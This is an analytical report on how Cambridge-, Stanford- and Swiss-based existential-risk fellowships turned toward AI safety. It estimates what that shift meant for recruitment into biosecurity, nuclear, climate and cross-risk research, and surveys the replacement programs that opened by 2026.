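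The mixed program also recruited for AI. A student could apply to work on viruses or space law, spend ten weeks in an office with AI fellows, and end up in AI policy. But the fellowship may not have caused these moves. Some fellows were admitted through an area that wasn't their first choice, so a biosecurity fellow who later worked on AI may have wanted to do so from the start.

Some people had also moved toward AI before they reached Cambridge. Claire Dennis had studied climate and AI policy at Princeton and represented the university at the COP27 climate conference. She joined the 2023 fellowship to work on AI governance and now works on it at Microsoft. If she left climate policy, she did so before the fellowship, and a place in the climate stream might not have kept her in the field.

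The fellowship itself was one of the main employers of fellows who stayed with their original risk. Futerman, Delaney and Hanna Pálya were three of the eight biosecurity and climate fellows in 2022, and all three helped manage ERA's fellows in the same fields a year later. A check on alumni in summer 2023 would have counted them all as successes for biosecurity and climate change, but their positions depended on streams that ERA closed in spring 2024. Delaney now works on AI policy.

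Sarah Weiler is harder to classify. According to ERA, a year after her nuclear fellowship she was a data scientist at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, working on early warning of internal conflicts in non-EU countries. She had also been invited to join a nuclear-risk project. Most people would call this related work, but a strict count of full-time nuclear researchers would still leave her out.

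### The 2022 survey of SERI, CHERI and CERI fellows

In summer 2022 the three programs asked their fellows the same questions at the beginning, middle and end. Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least one of the three questionnaires and 50 answered the last. To stay anonymous, fellows made up a code and entered it each time, and as a result many answers could not be matched. Only 25 fellows' first and last questionnaires could be linked, so the evidence on how individuals changed covers about a third of the fellows.

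Participants estimated how likely they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. Their average estimate was about 80% at the start and did not measurably rise, though it had little room to. This suggests that the programs did not persuade many people to enter the field, because most of the people they admitted already intended to.

CHERI was a partial exception. Its fellows began with lower estimates of how likely they were to pursue such a career, and they changed their minds more. Four became much less likely to pursue one, but the largest increase was also at CHERI. Naomi Nederlof, its founder, said CHERI had deliberately admitted some people who knew little about existential risk, because committed applicants were more likely to find similar opportunities elsewhere. It had found most of these newcomers through Swiss university newsletters.

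Fellows also ranked AI far ahead of other existential risks at both the beginning and the end of the summer, although all three programs covered four risks. Technical AI alignment was among the most common career plans at the start. Climate change fell in the ranking over the summer, perhaps because fellows became less worried about it or because different people answered the two questionnaires. Since AI already ranked so high at the start, much of the later movement into AI probably reflects what fellows believed when they arrived.

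#### Did the fellows become better researchers?

Fellows gave the program an average rating of 5.7 for developing their research skills, on a scale of 1 to 10 where 5 meant as much as an academic internship of the same length. They chose networking, learning to do research and becoming a stronger candidate for academic jobs as the most valuable parts of the program. But at the end, they felt about as comfortable taking on a research project of a year or more as they had at the beginning.

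A reader found this odd and suggested that most fellows had been comfortable with research all along, which fits the scores fairly well. Fellows started out less comfortable with running an entrepreneurial project, such as founding an organization. Their comfort with that rose more than their comfort with research in all three programs, though none of the programs taught entrepreneurship. The survey's organizer suspected that young people gain a little confidence in everything as they get more experience.

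The organizer offered two other explanations. Fellows may have become better at research while also learning how hard it is. The individual answers give this some support, since many fellows became slightly more comfortable and a few became much less so, which roughly cancels out in the average. Alternatively, fellows may not have improved much but wanted to believe they had. Some had probably never done an academic internship and were comparing the program with one they imagined.

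The two results may not conflict, because fellows answered the skills question by comparing the program with an internship. A fellow who learned slightly more than an intern would have could truthfully answer 6 and still not feel ready for a doctorate. If ordinary internships don't make students more comfortable with long projects either, the two results are consistent. Mentor ratings, or an outside assessment of fellows' work before and after the program, would be a better test than another question about how fellows feel.

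For the other risk fields, the 5.7 matters most as a comparison with what fellows would otherwise have done. When asked, one of the most common answers fellows gave was an internship unrelated to existential risk. Others said they would have studied or done research independently, taken a job in effective altruism outside existential risk, or done nothing for their careers that summer. Fellows who gave up an academic internship apparently learned about as much about research as they would have there, and the fellowship added contacts and a focus on existential risk.

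By the end, in-person fellows had met about ten others they would feel comfortable asking for a career favor, compared with four for remote fellows. But a mixed cohort spreads these contacts across fields. If a nuclear fellow at Cambridge in 2022 had ten such contacts, spread evenly across the rest of the cohort, only one or two would have been nuclear fellows and two or three would have been AI fellows.

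### Estimating the extra entrants

The number of people a program adds to a field is a product of three things:

extra entrants per year = fellows in the field × share who stay × share of those who would not have entered otherwise

If a program has six biosecurity fellows a year, 50% of them stay in biosecurity, and 70% of those who stay would not have entered it otherwise, the program adds 6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 2.1 people a year to the field.

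Cambridge averaged about 5.5 fellows a year in biosecurity, 4 in nuclear risk and 3.5 in climate change over the two mixed summers with known or estimated figures. The number of fellows is the only input that comes mostly from records.

A reasonable estimate is that 40% to 60% of the 12 biosecurity, nuclear and climate fellows of 2022 stayed in those fields. ERA guessed that about 80% of its alumni were still doing relevant work, though most were still students, which would be 9.6 of the 12. At least two of the fellows, Chaudhry and Delaney, moved to AI, which leaves 7.6, or 63%. If Futerman's 75% referred to the nuclear stream, another three moved, which leaves 4.6, or 38%. The estimate depends on ERA's guess, and the share will fall as more alumni change jobs.

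There is hardly any direct evidence on what share of fellows would not have entered other risk fields without the programs. The 2022 survey suggests a low figure, because fellows were already set on existential-risk careers and became no more so. Some had already entered a risk field. According to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023), the fellow Jack O'Doherty was already writing a doctorate on US nuclear weapons strategy, so the fellowship could not have brought him into that field.

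Other evidence suggests a higher figure. A good reference or introduction may decide whether someone who intends to work on existential risk gets a job in it. Futerman pointed out that fellows in some of the non-AI areas were also newer to existential risk, and ERA reported that some of its 2023 fellows had never dealt with the subject before. At Chicago, which advertised its 2022 fellowship only to its own students, about two-thirds of the fellows were new to existential risk or effective altruism. Many of them wrote at the end, but not at the start, that they intended to work on existential risk.

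The table uses assumed values of 10% for the low estimate, 30% for the middle and 70% for the high one. The shares who stay are 40%, 50% and 60%.

| Field at Cambridge | Fellows a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Nuclear risk | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Climate change | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Together | 13 | 0.5 | 2 | 5.5 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the last input, the share of people who would not have entered the field otherwise. Moving from the lowest to the highest value for that share makes the answer seven times as large, while doing the same for the share who stay makes it one and a half times as large. Comparing participants with applicants who were turned down would therefore help more than better career tracking.

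The high estimate is probably too high, because the people who stay in a field tend to be those already committed to it. Suppose a program has ten fellows, five committed and five new to the field. Four of the committed fellows stay, as they would have anyway, and one newcomer stays because of the program. Half the fellows stay and half are newcomers, so multiplying ten by both shares gives 2.5 extra people, but the program adds only one. The 70% figure has this flaw because it is close to the share of newcomers among all of Chicago's fellows, not among those who stayed.

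The formula also counts fellows who took a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled. Leaving them out would lower all the estimates, especially in fields with few openings.

CHERI's conversion adds to the total by an unclear amount, because the survey's count by risk leaves out fellows who did not answer. If CHERI divided its 21 places in 2022 as Cambridge did, 12 of its fellows worked on biosecurity, nuclear risk or climate change, and including them would roughly double the figures in the table. CHERI's practice of admitting newcomers might raise its figure, since more of them would have done something else without the program, or lower it, since fewer might stay.

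None of these estimates includes rejected applicants. In 2023 ERA received 333 applications outside AI and rejected more than 300. Accepted fellows who reported how long they spent on their applications averaged almost seven hours, much of it presumably reading about a risk and looking for a research question. If the same effort led 1% of the rejected applicants into one of these fields, that would be about three people, more than the middle estimate for the fellows themselves. ERA passed some candidates on to CHERI, XLab and MATS, but nobody seems to have tracked what happened to the rest.

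## What happened to recruitment into biosecurity?

In 2026, Chris Bakerlee, who works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, counted about 160 people worldwide working full time on reducing existential biological risk. 80,000 Hours estimated that AI safety had more than 1,000 people in 2025. Biosecurity probably lost only a handful of recruits because of the fellowships that dropped it. AI's broader appeal to talented newcomers may have drawn away many more. People in biosecurity are also cautious about discussing dangerous information, which may have kept many more out.

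Bakerlee's count left out anyone for whom biosecurity was only part of the job, and anyone whose work helped somewhat but did not aim directly at existential risk. These criteria excluded nearly all ordinary public health work. The count included everyone at organizations devoted to existential biological risk, even employees who cared more about the other benefits of their work.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the same team, gave a lower figure in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours: fewer than 100 people working full time on strategies that would cover the worst cases. The field may have grown since then, or Bakerlee may have used a broader definition.

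Pivotal estimated that possibly fewer than 30 people were working on defense-in-depth. This means layers of protection that would still work if an attempt to prevent an outbreak failed, such as masks, clean indoor air, early detection and quick medical countermeasures. One cohort of 20 fellows could noticeably enlarge a group that small. But Bakerlee thought that the field most needed people who could take charge of a project and finish it, and that a lack of biology training was seldom the obstacle. A fellowship for junior researchers could therefore add people without relieving the worst shortage.

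### The funder asks for more biosecurity training

In early 2026 Abbey, of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, wrote that biosecurity was probably neglected "on the margin" relative to AI safety, meaning that the next trained person or grant would probably do more good in biosecurity, even if AI is the larger risk. Abbey expected AI progress to make it much easier for a malicious person, or an AI outside human control, to engineer a dangerous pathogen, and so wanted more people preparing defenses.

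Abbey asked for talks, workshops and mentored research on four kinds of defense: protective equipment, barriers and air disinfection in buildings, warning systems that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen, and rapid medical countermeasures. An AI program unable to run a separate biosecurity fellowship could add a biosecurity track instead. Abbey thought Berlin and Brussels would suit new programs, and praised the existing biosecurity communities in Boston and Washington.

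The call mentioned a handful of programs on AIxBio, the overlap of AI and biosecurity, but only one organization that recruited exclusively for biosecurity, the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. Replies to Abbey described more activity. Student research programs in London, Oxford, Cambridge and Boston had biosecurity tracks, as did one with branches at Berkeley, Chicago and Purdue. Another organizer had invited people to run local versions of an introductory course and had nearly 40 applicants with three weeks to go.

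Biosecurity had begun to return before the call. ERA closed applications for its first AIxBio fellowship on 5 November 2025, and SPAR, a remote research program, was already looking for biosecurity mentors that month. Pivotal and MATS announced their programs after the call, so it may have influenced them. The funder, Coefficient Giving, also offered money through its biosecurity team, which invited proposals in spring 2026 and later recommended a grant for Pivotal's new fellowship.

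### Four AI programs add biosecurity

| Program | Dates | Place | Fellows in biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub | 8 weeks in early 2026; 10 weeks from 6 July 2026 | Cambridge | No known figure |
| SPAR | 16 February to 16 May 2026 | Remote, part time | No known figure |
| Pivotal | 3 August to 2 October 2026 | London | At least 20 planned |
| MATS | 28 September to 4 December 2026; 19 January to 10 April 2027 | Mainly Berkeley and London | No known figure |

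The Cambridge program came out of a volunteer group, the Hub. Sandy Hickson, then a doctoral student in genetics, and Grace Braithwaite, a former doctor in Britain's National Health Service, founded it in November 2023. They ran a reading group and talks, and about 100 people came to their 2024 symposium. Coefficient Giving agreed to pay for a full-time employee, and Braithwaite took the job in November 2025. The Hub then helped ERA set up its AIxBio fellowship and helped SPAR set up its biosecurity stream.

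ERA wanted people with experience in policy, the life sciences, public health or machine learning. The first cohort presented posters in March, at the end of the program, at a symposium in the Cambridge Union. According to Braithwaite, around half of the cohort had jobs in biosecurity by spring.

This is the only known employment result from the new programs, and it is encouraging but hard to interpret. If the cohort was the size of one of ERA's AI tracks, usually 8 to 12 fellows, half would be four to six people. Some may already have had biosecurity jobs, or been close to getting one, since ERA accepted professionals and doctoral students. The result also came only weeks after the program ended. That is little time for a fellowship to change someone's career, though a well-qualified applicant could have started a job they had already lined up.

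The second round lasted ten weeks, two more than the first. Fellows received pay equivalent to £34,125 a year, or about £6,600 in total, plus housing and meals, according to EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026). They shared social events with ERA's AI fellows, who were in Cambridge at the same time.

Pivotal's Frontier Biodefense Fellowship had the widest range of subjects. Besides AIxBio, it covered protective equipment, detection, medical countermeasures, policy, emergency planning, and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life). Pivotal used "biodefense" to mean systems that protect people after prevention has failed. It welcomed engineers, founders and people who could run projects, and did not require a background in biology. Fellows received £6,000 to £8,000 for nine weeks and could apply for up to two more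 months of support. There are no known results yet.

In MATS's new biosecurity track, some mentors offered projects on measuring how much AI systems help people with laboratory work, or on screening synthetic DNA orders. Other projects did not need to involve AI. MATS's *Aman Patel, Adin Richards* lists possible projects such as measuring how well improvised air filters work and designing exercises for emergency managers. MATS wanted technical work that could plausibly make a difference within 6 to 12 months.

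SPAR asked for the smallest commitment, 5 to 20 hours a week on a three-month project, so participants could keep a job or stay in school. It added biosecurity as a subject in spring 2026, when it offered more than 130 projects. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative also started an AIxBio fellowship.

Biosecurity almost certainly has more places now than it had in the mixed fellowships, though figures are missing for three of the four programs. Pivotal alone planned for at least 20 fellows in one summer, while Cambridge had about 11 in biosecurity over the summers of 2022 and 2023 combined.

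### Offices were easier to share than mentors

The AI organizations already had most of what a fellowship needs. Pivotal put its biodefense fellows in the same London office as its AI fellows and gave them weekly meetings with a research manager. ERA had housing, visa support and workshops on research skills, but it still had to recruit specialist staff and advertised for one to three AIxBio research managers for 2026. Selection methods also carried over. Applicants to MATS's biosecurity track filled in the same general application as everyone else, then applied to particular mentors.

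The AI organizations could not supply experienced biosecurity researchers, because so few exist. Pivotal named 17 mentors for its first cohort, equal to about a tenth of Bakerlee's count. At least four of them also offered projects at MATS: Patel, Jacob Swett of Blueprint Biosecurity, Sebastian Oehm and Askar Kleefeldt. Gary Abel, chief scientist of a DNA screening company, has mentored for SPAR, ERA and MATS. Evan Fields, a researcher at the nonprofit SecureBio, warned MATS applicants that one of his proposed projects would probably have started in another fellowship before they arrived.

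Four biosecurity programs can each announce a strong list of mentors while drawing on many of the same people, so their combined capacity is smaller than the lists suggest. Pivotal was unsure whether it would find enough mentors for later cohorts. In AI safety, by contrast, MATS has turned away most of the people who applied to mentor.

Shared offices also help less when the mentors live elsewhere. Patel and Richards's fellows were to work in Washington and Fields's fellows in Boston, away from MATS's main offices in Berkeley and London.

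Patel and Richards both work for Coefficient Giving, so their fellows learn directly from the organization most likely to fund their next project. This helps those who want to start a company or nonprofit, but it also concentrates a lot of influence in one team. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity staff worked out the four kinds of defense, its capacity-building staff asked programs to teach them, and its grants pay for much of the training. A newcomer who thinks the team has the wrong priorities will find few independent mentors.

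### Does the AI framing leave out natural pandemics?

Recruitment into biosecurity varied by program. SPAR accepted biosecurity as part of ensuring that "transformative AI goes well." MATS, in its call for winter 2027, described its biosecurity track as "focused on preventing catastrophic biological risk from AI." ERA named both engineered and natural threats, though in the context of AI progress. Pivotal treated AIxBio as one of eight areas.

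The projects are often broader than these descriptions. Respirators and cleaner indoor air protect against natural viruses as well as engineered ones, and a system that detects unfamiliar genetic material works wherever the material came from. Someone who cares mainly about natural pandemics could do useful work at Pivotal, and probably with several of the mentors at MATS.

Research on why natural outbreaks start, or on how weak health systems cope with them, fits less obviously into these programs. In June 2026, delegates from 88 countries met in Kuala Lumpur to discuss global health security during a growing outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter from biosecurity groups. A student who wanted to work on that outbreak over the summer would have done better to look for a position in public health.

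Two replies to Abbey's post pointed out omissions of this kind. One commenter was interested in disease surveillance in poorer countries, where researchers have few places to gain experience. They suggested cheap pilot projects, such as sampling the air in schools and clinics, which could both detect outbreaks and train local scientists. The other commenter wanted to add strategy to the four defenses. A government has to decide whether to keep a disease out entirely or only slow its spread, and the commenter cited five jurisdictions, including New Zealand and Taiwan, that chose to keep COVID-19 out. After adjustment for age, all five had fewer deaths than expected over the first two years.

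Still, the AI framing is probably not the main reason for these gaps. The older mixed fellowships also asked for work on existential risk, and the Stanford professors who started SERI did not consider COVID-19 an existential risk. Snyder-Beattie attributes more than 99% of existential biological risk to engineered threats. Anyone who accepts that estimate will give natural outbreaks little attention, whether or not the program is framed around AI.

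### The routes that never closed

Biosecurity had its own training before the university initiatives existed, and much of it continued while those initiatives turned to AI. The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative (ELBI), a part-time fellowship at Johns Hopkins University, chose 25 people from more than 270 applicants for 2026, its thirteenth year. It has more than 330 alumni, according to *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). That is twice Bakerlee's count, because his definition excludes much of the wider profession.

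Open Philanthropy, which funded the AI programs, also supported ELBI, so it had not abandoned biosecurity training. The 2026 class included officials from the World Health Organization, the US State Department and the UK Cabinet Office, and researchers at SecureBio and the AI policy institute GovAI. One fellow, Maximilian Görlitz, was working for the European Commission when Johns Hopkins announced the class. Pivotal later listed him as a mentor from Blueprint Biosecurity.

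ELBI serves a different purpose from a summer research placement. Its fellows attend three workshops of several days each and build a professional network. They must have, or be studying for, a master's degree or doctorate, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Apply to the ELBI Fellowship*. Most of Cambridge's 2022 fellows were undergraduates, so would not have qualified.

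Other routes also suit people who have already chosen the field. George Mason University runs a graduate program in biodefense, described in the Pandora Report (2026). *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* mentions a fellowship on ending bioweapons programs and a mid-career bootcamp, both offered by the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute. Brown University's pandemic center planned to place at least five fellows in 2026 with organizations such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, to work on policies to reduce biological threats in Africa. The center's *Fellowship Announcement* does not present this as AI work.

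An undergraduate in 2024 or 2025 could still take an online course or join a student research group, but it had become hard to find a full-time, paid summer program in which to find out whether biosecurity suited them.

### Did the turn to AI cause the shortage?

The closures themselves explain very little of it. Cambridge had no biosecurity stream in the summers of 2024 and 2025. At the middle estimate of 0.8 extra entrants a year, the field missed out on fewer than two people over those summers, and at the high estimate fewer than five, or about 1% to 3% of a field of 160. Pivotal and XLab also stayed open to biosecurity projects for at least part of that time.

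The timing doesn't fit either. One person who replied to Abbey said that biosecurity recruitment had been "extremely neglected for a long time," which suggests that the shortage began before the closures of 2024. There is also no sign that the field shrank after the closures. The two available counts are fewer than 100 people in 2025 and about 160 in 2026, though they may have used different definitions.

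AI may have hurt biosecurity recruitment more by attracting people who never applied to a mixed fellowship. *AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more* suggested that too many people concerned about global catastrophes may have moved into AI, where work had higher status and experience with a new technology was good for a career. In the discussion, its author added that AI was interesting and paid better, and admitted that such things had influenced their own choices.

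If one in twenty of the roughly 1,000 people who joined AI safety between 2017 and 2025 would otherwise have gone into biosecurity, that field lost about 50 people, almost a third of its present size. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real share. Many AI researchers have skills that biosecurity uses less, and some would never have worked on catastrophic risks without an interest in AI.

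A lack of money or jobs is a less likely cause, at least recently. The same writer had heard from leading biosecurity specialists that funding was available but too few people could run a large project on their own. The July issue of GCBR Organization Updates listed openings at about ten organizations for engineers, a chief operating officer and several assistants, as well as scientists.

### Caution about hazardous information

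Concern about information hazards also gave biosecurity a reason to recruit quietly. In this field, an information hazard is true information that would make a biological catastrophe more likely if the wrong person learned it. In a post from before the fellowships turned to AI, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish described the effect on newcomers: "If you're not already an expert, you're encouraged to stay away from this topic."

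Later advice was friendlier but still cautious. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) asked participants in an online course to consult others, ideally senior people in the field, before publishing a blog post or launching a hackathon. They reasoned that if 24 people think of something dangerous and keep it to themselves, the 25th can still make it public, and nobody can take it back. To make newcomers less afraid, they also listed topics that were generally safe to discuss and offered an anonymous way to ask for advice.

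Such caution can slow recruitment even when everybody applies it sensibly. AI safety grew partly through public argument, and the first MATS participants wrote posts about existing research as part of their training. A student who wanted to do the same in biosecurity was supposed to check with a senior person first, and the field had very few senior people. Students also had less to read, because the people most worried about biological risks could not explain their worries in detail. This made it difficult for students to decide whether to devote their careers to those risks.

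One commenter on the AIxBio post thought this caution was a main reason why effective altruists chose AI. It had left few good ways into work on the worst biological risks, and may have made the case for those risks less convincing. The post's writer first replied that AI's money, novelty and social appeal were probably more important, but eventually agreed that poor recruitment and communication were probably "the biggest thing."

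Bakerlee has since changed his position somewhat. In 2026 he wrote that he and others had given too much weight to information hazards and too little to the downsides of caution. He still discouraged people from thinking up ways to do harm. But he now saw secrecy as more harmful because there was less time to prepare, and openness as less harmful because freely available AI models might reveal dangerous information anyway. Because he helped write the field's advice to newcomers, his view that it was too cautious is good evidence that the caution had downsides, though it doesn't show how many recruits the field lost as a result.

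The mixed fellowships suggest that this explanation has limits. In 2023 ERA had almost as many applicants in biosecurity as in climate change, a field with no comparable secrecy. Cambridge's fellows also found plenty to study, such as how DNA orders are screened, without publishing anything dangerous. Caution may have kept people from hearing about biosecurity or trusting the case for it, but it did not stop programs from filling their places.

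Organizers now recruit more openly. In April 2026 the Hub, the training organization BlueDot Impact and the research group Apart Research held a three-day hackathon on AI and biosecurity, according to CyberBio26, a workshop where they presented the results. The 2024 guidance was adapted for a course that BlueDot ran. Hackathons could still do harm, but this one had experienced organizers and focused on defensive subjects such as early warning.

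Programs have also found ways to admit newcomers to sensitive work without making all of it public. MATS mentors discuss publication rules with their fellows early in the program. In Abel's group, fellows sign a confidentiality agreement and let others review their work for possible misuse before publishing. A fellow who cannot publish will have less to show the next employer, which makes a mentor's reference more valuable in biosecurity than in most AI research.

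## What happened to recruitment into nuclear, climate and cross-risk research?

Nuclear policy and climate science have their own degrees, fellowships and employers, so neither depended much on the mixed fellowships. Between 2020 and 2026 the main US government nuclear fellowship grew by half, while independent arms control groups lost a major funder. Research on the most extreme cases, such as whether climate change could cause civilization to collapse, has few paid positions. Research on how risks interact has almost no training outside the mixed fellowships and a few university centers. The fellowships' shift to AI probably hurt these two small fields most.

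No study or survey seems to have measured how the shift to AI safety training affected recruitment into nuclear, climate and cross-risk research. The evidence consists of the size of other programs, what people in the nuclear field say about recruitment, and accounts from a few fellows.

### The government route into nuclear work grew

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and tries to stop the spread of nuclear materials and technology. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) runs NNSA's graduate fellowship, which pays people to work for a year in a government office. The fellowship had 48 fellows in 2020–21 (PNNL, *Nuclear Security Fellowship Completes First Virtual Cohort*, 2021) and 72 in 2025–26 (PNNL, 2026). The 24 added places are six times as many as Cambridge's nuclear stream had in 2022.

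Applications to the National Nuclear Security Administration Graduate Fellowship Program (NGFP) rose later and faster. PNNL's *NGFP Annual Report 2022* (2022) gives more than 260 applicants for the 2021–22 class, and its *National Nuclear Security Administration Graduate Fellowship Program Class of 2024–2025 Annual Report* gives 333 for 2024–25. That was 40% more than the year before, which implies about 240 applicants for 2023–24. The next class drew more than 650, but it was the first to include people with only a bachelor's degree, which probably explains some of the increase.

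This growth is hard to compare with the loss of an existential-risk fellowship, because many of the fellows work on weapons. In 2024–25, some helped expand production of plutonium parts for warheads, while others worked on export controls or on detecting smuggled nuclear material. Whether maintaining warheads lowers the risk of nuclear war depends on how much one trusts deterrence. A few projects were close to what the mixed programs wanted. Sam Faulstich, for example, combined several atmospheric models to update estimates of how fallout spreads, and the results were then compared with records of 1950s nuclear tests.

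About 70% of that class took jobs connected with national security. These employers need people. The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future*, a March 2026 study that the NNSA paid for, reports that about 18% of the agency's roughly 62,000 workers, including those at its laboratories and plants, could already retire. The study draws on 17 interviews, a roundtable with 12 specialists and earlier research. It attributes the difficulty in recruiting to pay, slow security clearances, remote sites, competition from industry and some candidates' moral doubts about nuclear weapons. A summer fellowship in Cambridge could have done little about most of these problems.

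The nuclear engineering department at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, admitted nearly 40% fewer graduate students than the year before, even though more had applied, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE releases 2025 NEUP and NSUF funding*. Universities had limited admissions because they did not know whether they would receive federal money to support the students.

### Independent arms control groups had less money

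Outside government, the prospects were worse. In *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, Spencer Gross, a member of a program for young foreign policy professionals, writes that career openings in nuclear policy have narrowed as money has moved to pandemics, AI and climate change. He puts philanthropic funding for reducing nuclear risk at $40 million to $50 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving alone committed to biosecurity in 2025.

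Gross expects annual philanthropic funding for nuclear security to fall because the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 30% of it, has left the field. MacArthur made more than $30 million in final nuclear grants between 2020 and 2023. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated the resulting gap at about $5 million a year, after counting new funders. MacArthur's share would have been $12 million to $15 million a year on Gross's figures, so Toma apparently expected new funders to replace more than half of it. MacArthur began its final grants before most of the university fellowships existed, so the fellowships' turn to AI cannot have caused its departure.

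One recipient of those grants was the Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship, which places recent graduates with arms control and peace organizations. The fellowship's *Meet our Fellows* lists seven fellows for fall 2024 and spring 2025, and five for the following two semesters. This drop is consistent with Gross's account, but two people are too few to prove much.

Gross also worries about the February 2026 expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons. Inspections under such treaties had trained generations of inspectors, analysts and diplomats, and no fellowship can easily replace that experience.

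Training for people already in the field has held up better. CSIS's *Nuclear Scholars Initiative Class of 2026* names at least 26 participants in a program of monthly workshops in Washington, and GMF (2026) announced the first cohort of a nuclear leadership fellowship. Ploughshares, a foundation that works on nuclear weapons, welcomed eight people to the third cohort of a fellowship for "emerging and established leaders" (*Nuclear Futures Fellows*, 2026). A ten-day University of California boot camp in July 2026 had more than 30 participants, at least 13 of whom worked at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory (UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp*, 2026).

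Adding up these places would overstate the number of newcomers, because people move from one program to the next. Shafaq Khan was a Scoville fellow and then a Ploughshares fellow before joining the CSIS class, and at least three of her classmates were current or former NNSA graduate fellows.

#### A degree that closed for new students

One of the best-known degrees in the field also stopped taking students for a while. In August 2025, Middlebury College's trustees voted to end all in-person programs at the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, including its master's in nonproliferation and terrorism studies. The last students entered that program in spring 2026, according to the Middlebury Institute's *Master of Arts in Nonproliferation and Terrorism Studies*. A year after the vote, Soka University of America (2026) announced that it would take over the campus and continue the degree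 from fall 2027.

Therefore, nobody could start the degree in fall 2026. Foreign students, who make up more than 40% of the Monterey student body, face further uncertainty because Soka University of America was still seeking approval to sponsor their visas, according to its *Apply to the Monterey Institute*.

Middlebury kept the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research center in Monterey. Its summer program is the closest equivalent to Cambridge's old nuclear stream. Undergraduates do their own research with an expert mentor and attend talks and workshops together. The program took ten fellows in 2026, more than twice as many as the Cambridge stream took in 2022. They came from Middlebury and partner institutions such as Dartmouth College and the University of Georgia. In *Training the Next Generation* (2026), Toki, who helps run the program, describes it as one of the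 few of its kind in the world.

### Climate science kept its people but lost a question

Students have never needed an existential-risk fellowship to become climate scientists, because universities offer the degrees and governments pay for much of the research. Cambridge's climate stream instead paid a few people to spend a summer studying whether warming, or an attempt to stop it, could cause a civilization-wide catastrophe.

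Some fellows already had a related specialty. In his 2023 message to geoengineering researchers, Gideon Futerman wrote that past fellows had studied solar geoengineering in particular. Someone who already models the atmosphere can take up a new research question for such a summer without changing profession. After ERA closed the stream, similar researchers probably stayed in climate science and worked on less extreme topics.

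Losing two to five fellows a summer would make little difference to climate science as a whole. It might matter to the study of extreme climate risk, since so few people work on it, but nobody seems to have counted the field's positions or its young researchers.

The nearest alternative is probably climate security, the study of how warming affects conflict and military planning. Rebecca Spencer, one of the CSIS scholars, held a fellowship in that field at the Council on Strategic Risks. She now advises the US defense department on North Korean and Iranian weapons programs, and studies how climate change may affect nuclear issues in Asia. Her career shows that a researcher can combine two of the risks without a mixed fellowship. But most climate security research concerns harms much less severe than collapse, so it would not replace what Cambridge offered.

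### What two fellows got from a mixed program

The stories of two former Cambridge fellows illustrate what such a program could add to an ordinary degree. Both are among the six profiles that ERA selected, so they don't show how often fellows benefited in these ways.

Sarah Weiler was taking a master's in international relations at a Danish university, with a focus on China, when she heard about the 2022 fellowship in a conversation with one of its organizers. She spent the summer comparing approaches to reducing nuclear risk and published the results as a series of posts. Staff at CSER and ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a disaster that destroys harvests, such as a nuclear winter, later invited her to a joint nuclear-risk project. The fellowship gave her time to survey a new subject and introduced her to people who worked on it.

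The other fellow, Ximena, had studied geography and was doing a master's in risk analysis. The contrast they drew between studying a hazard and studying who is vulnerable to it matters for policy. If soot from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests, a country that imports most of its food and keeps small reserves would suffer far more than one with full granaries. Researchers who studied only the soot would miss this difference and the possibility of saving lives by storing food.

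The existential-risk field gained at least as much from Ximena's fellowship as Ximena did, because Ximena brought in an idea that was standard elsewhere. Ximena said that arguing with people they disagreed with had shown them they could contribute something new. A specialized nuclear or climate program would have had less reason to admit someone with that idea.

### Research on how risks interact depends on a few centers

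The main new route into cross-risk research is CSER's one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience at the University of Cambridge. According to the university, students learn how one risk can cause or worsen another, and why governments find it hard to respond. They can apply to continue to a doctorate. Cambridge normally expects doctoral applicants to have a good master's degree, but may accept others with exceptional experience.

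These degrees teach the subject more thoroughly than a ten-week fellowship could, but a master's student has to pay tuition and study for a year, whereas CERI paid its fellows while they found out whether the work suited them. The degrees therefore replace the fellowship better for people who have already decided on the field than for undergraduates who are still choosing.

Cross-risk research at Stanford seems to have depended heavily on one researcher, Trond Undheim, and a field this small can lose much of its output when one person moves on. The Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* lists selected publications by the group around SERI's co-founder Stephen Luby. Undheim wrote or co-wrote five of the 11 items for 2024, including scenarios in which crises in AI, climate, synthetic biology and finance trigger one another. None of the three items for 2025 is about how risks interact, though the list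 is only a selection.

Stanford's security center, CISAC, still brings together researchers from different fields. Its nine predoctoral and postdoctoral fellows for 2026–27 include about four with nuclear interests, an epidemic modeler and a legal scholar who studies high-risk research on viruses. They can learn from one another much as fellows did at Cambridge, but each has an individual project, and the center does not require any of them to study existential risk or the links between risks.

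### What could a student apply for in 2026?

The table lists the main known routes for someone interested in nuclear war, extreme climate change or the links between risks.

| Program | Subjects | Places | Who it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERI summer fellowship | All four standard risks | No known figure | Stanford students |
| XLab summer fellowship | Nuclear security, AI, and their overlap | 15–20 planned | People with permission to work in the US |
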